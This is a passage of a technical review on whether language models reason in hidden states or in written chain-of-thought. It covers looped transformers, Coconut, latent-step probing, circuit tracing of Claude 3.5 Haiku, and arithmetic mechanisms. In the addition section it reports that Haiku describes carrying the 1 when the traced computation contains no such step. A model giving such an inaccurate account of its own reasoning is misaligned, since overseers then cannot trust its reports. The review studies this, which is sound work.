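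Each layer combines two values by averaging them and applying a fixed function $\phi$, with $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(1) = \phi(-1) = 1$. Equal values average to 1 or −1, which $\phi$ maps to 1, and different values average to 0, which $\phi$ maps to −1, so the result is always the product of the two values. Training only has to make attention pick the right pair at each position.

By the theorem, one training update per stage is enough to make the error on new inputs extremely small, with high probability. The number of examples needed per stage grows only slightly faster than $n^2$. Once a layer has learned its level, later updates leave it unchanged, so the next layer can build on its results.

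The proof depends on a network that already has much of the solution built in. The network has exactly $\log_2 k$ layers, and a set of fixed switches assigns one level of the tree to each. Attention depends only on position, and a special mask prevents it from reading values from the wrong levels. Huang and colleagues round the attention weights to whole numbers after each update to stop small errors from building up. They also replace the removed values with blanks instead of shortening the text, so the network still has a position for each intermediate value. The trained network can answer in a single forward pass, but it needs those extra positions.

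The result therefore shows how training in stages can overcome an obstacle to learning, but not whether an ordinary transformer would discover the levels on its own. Huang and colleagues note that applying their method to language models would require a way to divide a trace into levels, which is difficult when the text has no clear tree structure. The network also learns the product for only one hidden set of inputs, so it would have to be retrained for a different set.

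In a test of the method on a four-layer version of this network with $n = 30$ and $k = 16$, the loss rose briefly each time a level disappeared and then returned to nearly zero. After 2,000 training steps, the network answered every test problem correctly, and each layer attended to the pairs at its own level of the tree.

### Traces in pre-training

Large models encounter written solutions in much less controlled conditions. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens. The paper keeps general text separate from collections of reasoning solutions, which vary in size and quality, to control when the model sees the solutions.

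This kind of experiment can measure whether providing reasoning data early helps. It's harder to attribute a benefit to the written steps, because the solutions also add new problems, answers and subject matter, and may resemble the test questions more closely than general text does. A control group would need the same problems and answers without the steps, and the same amount of training computation. The experimenters would also have to test answers given without written steps, because a model that does better while writing may just have become better at writing useful steps.

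The results may also not apply to standard transformers, because the model combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, which pass a running state along the text. When Pengmei and colleagues trained a pure Mamba model on the comparison task, it failed on the reserved entities both with and without traces.

For released models, Hu and colleagues' measurements of effective depth give no sign that training on long traces makes the internal computation longer.

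### The trace, the hidden states and extra computation

If models can learn to do without some of their written steps, the reasoning may not happen in those steps. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study reasoning as a process in the hidden states and treat the trace as a partial report of it. Wang compares this view with two others that lead to different predictions.

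| What reasoning mainly depends on | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Changing them alters the reasoning, even if the trace is incomplete, misleading or absent |
| The written steps | Changing the meaning of a step has the strongest and most reliable effect on the answer |
| The amount of computation | Other ways of spending the same computation give similar gains |

Wang thinks the evidence favours the view that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states rather than in the written steps, though not for every task. Traces are often inaccurate about what influenced an answer. Probes can sometimes predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant steps. Changing a few internal features can improve a model's reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. Wang accepts that many of these studies don't hold computation constant, and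 that the written steps can matter more when a task is set up so that the answer depends on them.

The argument conflates whether a trace explains an answer well with whether it holds information the model needs. A trace can be a poor explanation and still hold that information. Puduppully and colleagues' models, for example, did not need a readable opening to the solution, but on long problems they still needed most of the steps. Experiments that change hidden states are similarly hard to interpret if the model is free to write, because the change may improve the answer by leading the model to write better steps. In that case, the trace is part of the cause.

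The best evidence that models need the written steps comes from Li and colleagues' experiment on permutations of five objects. Models that learned to predict the intermediate results but couldn't read them back mostly failed, so the benefit came from having the results in the text, not just from learning to predict them.

Wang's strongest evidence that computation matters comes from experiments with filler tokens. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of a trace when meaningless symbols replace its words. Wang takes this as evidence for the role of serial computation, but fillers, like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis, mostly allow more parallel computation. They can replace a trace when its steps could run in parallel, but not when each step depends on the one before.

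In a long chain of dependent steps, a token extends the chain only by carrying a result, so the written content can't be fully separated from the extra serial computation. Wang proposes experiments that change only the meaning of a step and hold the amount of computation constant. Wang says that if such changes repeatedly affected answers more than matching changes to the hidden states did, the case for treating hidden states as the default would weaken.

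## Reusing layers instead of adding them

A looped transformer gains serial steps without gaining parameters. This helps with the question of scale because making an ordinary transformer deeper adds both serial steps and storage capacity, so it is hard to tell which one produced an improvement.

Reusing layers also affects what they are likely to learn. As in the experiments with shared layers, one copy of a fact can serve every round. The same weights also have to be useful in every round, which favours an operation worth repeating, such as "follow one more link". The layers could still learn to do something different in each round, because the hidden state could carry a count of the rounds so far.

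### Looping a block of layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers, in three groups. Two layers, the prelude $P$, turn the text $x$ into hidden states $e$. Four layers, the core $R$, run $r$ times. The last two layers, the coda $C$, turn the final state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

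$e = P(x)$, then $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$ for $i = 1, \dots, r$, then $p = C(s_r)$.

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The core receives $e$ again in every round, so it doesn't have to preserve the text between rounds. With 32 rounds, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, so an ordinary transformer with 132 separate layers of this width would need about 50 billion.

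Training used 795 billion tokens of public data, with a large share of code and mathematics. The number of rounds varied randomly around an average of 32, so the model had to make usable predictions after both shorter and longer computations.

A model with a loop may not learn to use it. In Geiping and colleagues' first training run, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous round, and it predicted text equally well with one round or 32. The team fixed this by rearranging the normalisation steps and lowering the learning rate.

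The finished model depended heavily on the loop. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of science questions (the two ARC sets and SciQ) and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short text.

| Rounds | Layers passed | ARC, easy (%) | ARC, challenge (%) | SciQ (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 47.1 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 84.8 | 36.1 |
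| 8 | 36 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 91.5 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 93.6 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 93.5 | 65.2 |

SciQ, which mostly tests recall, levels off early. Geiping and colleagues also describe HellaSwag as almost at its peak after eight rounds, but in their own results its score then rises another 20 points.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0% with one round to between 35% and 42% with 32 rounds, depending on how strict the answer checker was. The model wrote out its steps in this test, so the result shows that more rounds improve the computation behind each token, but not that they can replace a written trace.

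To separate the effect of looping from that of the data, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same eight layers but ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens, this model solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved 9% to 10%. The two models had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped model did far more computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

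A rough comparison gives little reason to think that looping uses computation better than adding parameters does. Training computation grows with parameters times tokens. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its training computation was close to the looped model's (7 × 4 versus 32 × 0.8). It scored 62% to 66% on the same GSM8K test. But OLMo 2 had different and more carefully chosen data, while Geiping and colleagues could do only one full run, with an untested data mixture.

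The number of rounds the model needs doesn't behave like a count of reasoning steps. When Geiping and colleagues let the model stop once another round barely changed its predictions, it took an average of 3.5 more rounds on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. On the harder ARC questions, the useful number of rounds grew with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 8–12 with no examples to about 20 with one and 32 with 25 or more. Some of the rounds may therefore gather information from the text.

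They also plotted how hidden states moved from round to round. Many settled at a fixed point. Some circled, including the state for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and others drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could use to count rounds. These are observations of selected examples, and without interventions they can't establish whether the model uses the circling to do arithmetic.

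*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra round of looping makes the user wait longer, and that the stored attention data normally grows with the number of rounds. Geiping and colleagues reduced the storage by keeping data from only four rounds, with no loss on a conversation benchmark.

### Feeding the hidden state back as input

A model can also reuse all its layers by adding positions to the sequence. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Hao and colleagues call this hidden state a continuous thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model goes back to writing tokens.

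Like a written token, a continuous thought carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A 12-layer model that produces six thoughts before it answers can use 84 layers in sequence to compute its answer. Each thought takes up a position in the context, as a written token does, whereas looping a block adds no positions. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) treats this as a main difference between the two approaches.

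Hao and colleagues trained a pretrained GPT-2 with an adapted version of Deng and colleagues' method of removing written steps in stages. At stage $k$, they replaced the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts and computed the training loss only on the remaining text. For GSM8K, they set $c$ to 2, and the final model used six continuous thoughts.

They also tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of problems about invented categories. In one problem, the model might read that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, among dozens of irrelevant statements, and then have to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus.

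| Training | GSM8K (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the full trace | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages, with blank tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On ProsQA, nearly all the benefit came from training in stages. Feeding back the hidden state added less than half a point over blank tokens, which carry nothing back to the first layer. On GSM8K, feeding it back added ten points, so the longer chain seems to matter there.

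Hao and colleagues argue that the thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which keeps several routes open at once. They interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, had it continue in words and recorded how likely it was to name each category next. In one problem, "lempus" had the highest probability after one thought, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step. But a model that is unsure which step is right would also spread its probabilities. And since blank tokens do almost as well on these problems, the fed-back states can't be essential to solving them.

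On GSM8K, accuracy rose as thoughts were added from $c = 0$ to $c = 2$, then fell slightly at $c = 3$, when the training loss spiked as the extra thoughts came in. Larger models gained less from the method. With $c = 1$, accuracy went from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B, compared with training on answers alone. Hao and colleagues suspect that long training on text makes it harder to switch from text to these thoughts. The Llama models also used fewer thoughts than GPT-2 and trained with the method for much less time, so these results don't show that the benefit shrinks with size.

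### Whether latent steps match reasoning steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a model with six continuous thoughts solves a six-step problem by doing one step in each thought. They used a model trained with a method called CODI. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a student model to answer after continuous thoughts while matching its hidden states to those of a teacher that writes out its steps. In Liang and Pan's experiments, the teacher and student are two modes of one small transformer with three layers, two attention heads per layer and six thoughts.

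Each problem is a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and the model has to compute

$s_1 = x_1$, then $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

For the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the middle value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16.

With three numbers, probes could read the middle value at all six thoughts. Liang and Pan then swapped in a hidden state from a problem with the same last number but a different middle value. If 7 replaces 13 in the example, the answer should become 36. When they made the swap at the marker that opens the latent phase, the answer changed to match in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first thought, 72% at the second and under 1% at the fifth. Probes could still read the middle value in the later thoughts, but it had almost no effect on the answer.

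The largest effect came before the first thought. The model had apparently computed the middle value while it was still processing the question, and the thoughts mostly passed it on. Attention-blocking results support this. Accuracy was 97% when the second thought was the only thought or marker the answer position could attend to, and 5% when the opening marker was the only one. The last number reached the answer position directly, by a separate route.

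On three-step problems, the model formed both intermediate values in most runs. On problems with four to 31 steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. Using up to 20 thoughts or seven layers on the 31-step problems didn't change this.

A model can answer such problems without tracking every step because taking remainders can discard information. Suppose the divisor is 50 and the last two numbers are 10 and 5. Whatever the earlier value $s$ was, the result is $(10s + 1) \times 5 + 1 = 50s + 6$, which always leaves a remainder of 6. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 give some different values the same remainder. When the divisor is 41, a prime, no multiplier does this, so the answer depends on the whole list. Liang and Pan's models did much worse with prime divisors, and the late intermediate values disappeared too. The same happened on a task without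 arithmetic in which they could set how often a step discarded information.

A correct answer to a 31-step problem isn't evidence that the model performed 31 internal steps. The models saw only 2,500 examples of each length, so their failure on primes may reflect a lack of training as much as a limit of the design.

In one control experiment, Liang and Pan stopped matching the hidden states but kept training the same network to write traces, and the late intermediate values still formed. When they also removed the training on traces, those values disappeared. Training this small network to write steps apparently changed what it computed when it didn't write them, though the training didn't produce a full step-by-step procedure.

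### A search that works beyond its training depth

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a more general procedure, which a network learned without traces. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems like those in ProsQA. The training problems needed three to six hops, and the harder test problems needed seven to twelve.

| Version | What happens before the answer | Accuracy on 7–12 hops |
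|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing | lower |
| Pause | six identical blank tokens | lower |
| Trace | the network writes the shortest proof | lowest |
| Full latent | six fed-back hidden states | high |
| Bottleneck latent | the same, but the answer can use only those six states | highest |

All versions except the direct one did well on new problems of the same lengths as those in training. They did so partly through a shortcut, since the correct candidate in the training graphs tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang redirected irrelevant links to reverse this difference, accuracy fell sharply for the direct and pause versions but changed much less for the latent versions.

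The trace version used a different shortcut, picking its first written step partly by counting the links into and out of each option. It had to produce that step after one pass through four layers, while the latent versions computed six more states before writing anything. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on traces. A version that computed latent states and then wrote a proof would help separate that effect from the effect of the extra computation.

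Cheng and Zhang tested what the latent states do using problems with two chains, one leading from the starting point to candidate A and the other ending at candidate B. They swapped two links at a chosen depth so that the starting point led to B, then copied one latent state from the altered problem into the original and let the network continue. If each state records how far a forward search has got, a swap near the start should affect the answer through early states, and a deep swap only through later ones. This pattern was clear in the bottleneck version, weaker in the full latent version, and absent in the pause version.

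The search depended mainly on 8 of the network's 20 attention heads and MLPs. Cheng and Zhang identified them by replacing components' outputs with averages during the latent steps and keeping only the components that mattered. On new problems with seven to twelve hops, the network with only these eight chose the same candidate as the full network 91% of the time. Agreement was 53% without them and 56% with eight random components, both close to chance. For a statement such as "A is B", one head in the last layer finds A and retrieves B, and the MLP in that layer helps write B into the next state. The next round can then look for links that start at B. Since six states were enough for twelve hops, each round must cover more than one hop.

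The network shows more of the signs of an internal reasoning procedure than the larger recurrent models do. Its answers depend causally on its intermediate results, and its method works on longer problems than those in training. But the clearest evidence comes from a design that stops the answer from drawing on the question directly. Cheng and Zhang also cite two recent studies of models without recurrence, which found search-like patterns that didn't always affect the answer.

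Cheng and Zhang's latent versions learned from answers alone, which Hao and colleagues' models failed to do. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Hao and colleagues had only 17,886 training problems for ProsQA. They also started from a pretrained model, while Cheng and Zhang started from random weights.

### Moving a trace into the loop

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) gives a theoretical construction in which $L$ rounds of a loop perform the computation that would otherwise take $L$ written tokens. With $L = 10$, a trace of 1,000 steps shrinks to 100 tokens. The tokens record only every tenth state of the computation, and the nine in between exist only in the model's hidden states. The total number of serial steps stays the same.

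The construction starts from a machine that stores its data in queues. At each step, the machine reads the front item of every queue and adds a new item at the back. Each round of the loop can look back only at what the same round stored for earlier tokens. Round 2, for example, cannot read what round 1 or 3 stored for those tokens. Each item therefore has to be in the right round's storage when the machine reads it.

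Zhou and Lu solve this by choosing the lengths of the queues. With $L = 3$ and a queue of length 7, the item at the front is always the one added six steps earlier. Six steps are two tokens of three rounds each, so the network finds the item from the same round two tokens back. Any queue length that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $L$ works the same way.

For a computation with $t$ steps and $s$ memory cells, the looped transformer needs a context of $s/L$ positions and $t \cdot s^{1/k}/L$ written tokens, up to constant factors. $k$ is a fixed whole number, and a larger $k$ reduces the overhead of the queues but requires more attention heads. $L$ can grow at most in proportion to $s^{1/k}$. The number of learned parameters doesn't grow with $L$. The proof assumes that the storage already contains the input in the right arrangement, and Zhou and Lu do not show that reading a prompt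 in the normal way would produce that arrangement.

They warn that such a computation may be hard to learn, because next-token training would check only every $L$-th state and provide no targets for the states in between. This is a conjecture, and they ran no experiments. It is consistent with Coconut's failure without stages and with the training run in which Geiping and colleagues' model made no use of its loop. Cheng and Zhang's networks are a counterexample for six latent steps on a simple task, but not for hundreds.

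### Extra parameters and extra steps

These results suggest that a procedure needs few parameters of its own. Eight components in a four-layer network were enough to search twelve hops ahead because the network could reuse them. An ordinary transformer has to learn the operation again in every layer that performs it. Extra width barely increases the number of steps it can perform in sequence. Extra layers allow more steps, but they can also hold more memorised facts and shortcuts, and nothing in the architecture biases training towards using them for steps.

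Geiping and colleagues propose that recurrence is good for learning patterns of reasoning and that models with many expert blocks are good for storing information. As support, they note that their looped model improved by 11 points on a set of science questions when the prompt included a relevant fact. But the ordinary models in the same comparison improved by 5 to 13 points, so the looped model's gain was not unusual.

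A decisive comparison at large scale would need an ordinary model with 132 separate layers, trained on the same data as the looped one and tested on problems longer than those in training. The ordinary model that Geiping and colleagues trained for comparison had only eight layers, so it shows the value of extra steps but not whether reusing weights produces a more general method than adding new ones. The causal evidence for latent procedures comes from networks of three and four layers on synthetic tasks, and Cheng and Zhang did not test looped transformers. Geiping and colleagues leave for future work whether training on written traces could move more of the reasoning into the loop.

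## Looking for a procedure in the activations of large models

The clearest accounts of an internal search come from small networks that learned only one task, so researchers knew which intermediate results to look for. They usually don't know this for a large language model, and a probe can only find a quantity that someone has thought to label. Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, doesn't require researchers to choose the quantities in advance. It splits the model's activity into many small parts and maps which parts affect which others.

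### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore describes the model's activity using features rather than neurons. A feature is active on only a small share of tokens and often responds to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6.

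The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used to find planned words. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell})$ and $\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$,

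where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and training determines the matrices $W$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active on a token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study a single prompt, the researchers also fix the attention patterns to those of the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLPs. On that prompt, the corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original, and the total input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them.

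An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group related features by hand.

### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

The error terms make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22% for Haiku, compared with about 12% for an 18-layer research model. Without error terms, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. (The test left out tokens that the original predicted very confidently.)

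The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the position it came from. This is a serious gap for studying reasoning, because choosing where to attend can be the main step. In Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network, for example, the backward search consisted of attention lookups.

The replacement can match the original's output perfectly and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the hidden states of both and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer.

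The length of a path in the graph depends on the type of transcoder, so it is not a count of the serial steps the model took. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, and the average path from input to output is 3.7 links long. The cross-layer transcoder collapses repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, and its average path for the same prompt is 2.3 links long.

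For these reasons the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku and got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe successful cases, which show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

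### The state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains a two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

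The more informative test replaced the intermediate result. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and recorded the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features would not have produced the new state's capital. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state also worked in some cases, but needed stronger changes to the features.

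In this case, Haiku had both a memorised route and a reasoning route available on the same prompt, so the question of whether a model memorises or reasons may have no single answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku again uses several routes at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. More generally, a correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 determine the sum.

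The second route depends on what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs. The model can't skip them and have one feature detect every sum of 5 directly. Before the threshold, the input to a feature that reads two copied numbers has the form $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, so

$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$.

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So the model needs an intermediate layer of narrower features, which later features can combine.

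The effects of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or 9 disabled the last-digit route and left the estimate mostly intact. With the 6 feature suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the 9 feature gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

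When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. The graph for the original calculation contains no such step, which is another reason not to rely on a model's description of its own method.

### The same parts in other contexts

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period begins at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts an end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

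Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature in the citation with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the same part of the model does the addition in both contexts. They don't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

The model can also use the result in a longer calculation. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer 9, but features that detect an unfinished expression also lead the model to multiply the 9 by 3, which gives 27. Reuse across tasks was the fourth sign of an internal reasoning procedure, and these cases are some of the best evidence of such reuse in a large model. However, they cover only a single operation, not a method for solving whole problems.

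Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this reuse emerged with scale, although their direct comparison of sizes is about languages. They gave Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and measured what share of the active features the translations had in common. The share was higher in Haiku, especially between languages with different scripts. But the 18-layer model's addition features have the same general structure as Haiku's, so the addition routes don't require a model of Haiku's size.

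### A clean algorithm in a small network

Whether Haiku's routes amount to an algorithm depends partly on what we compare them with. The best-known algorithm that researchers have recovered from a trained transformer is for modular addition, the kind of addition used on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 is 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on this task turn addition into rotation. Each number becomes an angle. On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, which add up to 420°, or one full turn and 60°, and 60° is 2. With $p$ numbers on the circle and $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the network can use the identities

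$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$,

$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$.

It can then score each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. On a large circle, neighbouring numbers get almost the same score, but adding the scores for several values of $k$ separates them.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. They found that the network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the rotation circuit, and finally removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the circuit was already growing while test accuracy stayed low. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed the partly built procedure.

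Transformers can learn more than one method for even this simple task. Lindsey and colleagues cite later work that found a different one, called the Pizza algorithm, in some transformers.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an algorithm in four pretrained language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They used problems with two numbers, such as 226 − 68, in which each number and the result was a single token.

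The researchers first patched each attention head and MLP with its activation from another problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network computed the answer there. The model kept 96% of its performance when the researchers replaced the activations of all other components with average values. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

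Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number left a certain remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics of this kind. Each heuristic makes many answers more likely, and the model answers 158 for 226 − 68 because more of them support 158 than any other number.

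Two experiments tested this account. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem had a much greater effect than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. This was true of both Llama models, so the one with 70 billion parameters had not replaced its heuristics with something else.

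The heuristics also seem to have been the main mechanism from early on. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. The final set of heuristics formed gradually, and targeted removal of heuristics reduced accuracy throughout. They found no sign that the model switched from one mechanism to another, as Nanda and colleagues' networks did.

The classification is open to some doubt because it relies on types of heuristic that people defined, and it counts a neuron as a match if its overlap with a type exceeds 60%. The models also read numbers of up to three digits as one token, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit. A model that reads single digits might learn something closer to the school method, as Bai and colleagues' multiplication network did.

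### Whether the accounts conflict

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that language models also add by rotation. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the paper found that a model represents a number by its size and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only these parts of the hidden states, the model retained much of its accuracy.

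In the earlier example of 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4° on the circle with period 100. These angles add up to 342°, which is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. The last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. This is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The period-100 circle gives an estimate and the period-10 circle corrects the last digit, much like the two routes in Haiku.

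The accounts make different predictions about what happens when researchers damage part of the mechanism.

| Account | Expected effect of damage |
|---|---|
| One rotation algorithm (Nanda and colleagues) | Removing one frequency makes the right answer less distinct for all pairs of numbers |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Removing one heuristic mainly affects problems that fit its pattern |
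| Circles of several sizes (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Removing the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 scrambles the last digit but preserves the approximate size |
| Parallel routes (Ameisen and colleagues) | Removing the last-digit route has the same effect, and removing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 mainly affects sums with those digits |

The first account is compatible with the others because it concerns small networks trained only on modular addition, which doesn't require tracking how large a sum is. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so circles alone can't solve it for arbitrarily large numbers.

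The other three accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 implements a heuristic for one remainder, and its activation is also a wave with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their features resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as combinations of waves. The model may represent numbers on circles, and individual neurons may apply heuristics to those representations.

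The researchers disagree about how much a single compact rule explains. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a more complex mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also found important features that waves don't describe, such as one for sums that begin with 95. The evidence that large models use an exact, uniform algorithm is therefore weaker than the evidence that they combine many rough rules.

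The result is still more than a shortcut, because the model uses the estimate and the last digit as intermediate results, and together they determine the answer for pairs of numbers it may never have seen. For two-digit addition, this meets most of the conditions for an internal reasoning procedure. Longer numbers would be a harder test, because an estimate accurate to within 5 is harder to make. Lindsey and colleagues list longer problems and multiplication among their open questions.

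### A shared space for intermediate results

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, so comparing models with them is slow. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a method that is easier to apply to many prompts. It builds on the logit lens, which can miss a concept that the early and middle layers encode differently from the last layer.

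The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this by measuring how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. For layer $\ell$ it computes

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$,

which is an average over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ at or after $t$. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then converting it to token scores gives a list of words that this state tends to make more likely, now or later. Averaging over many contexts removes effects that are specific to one text. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, the method is the ordinary logit lens.

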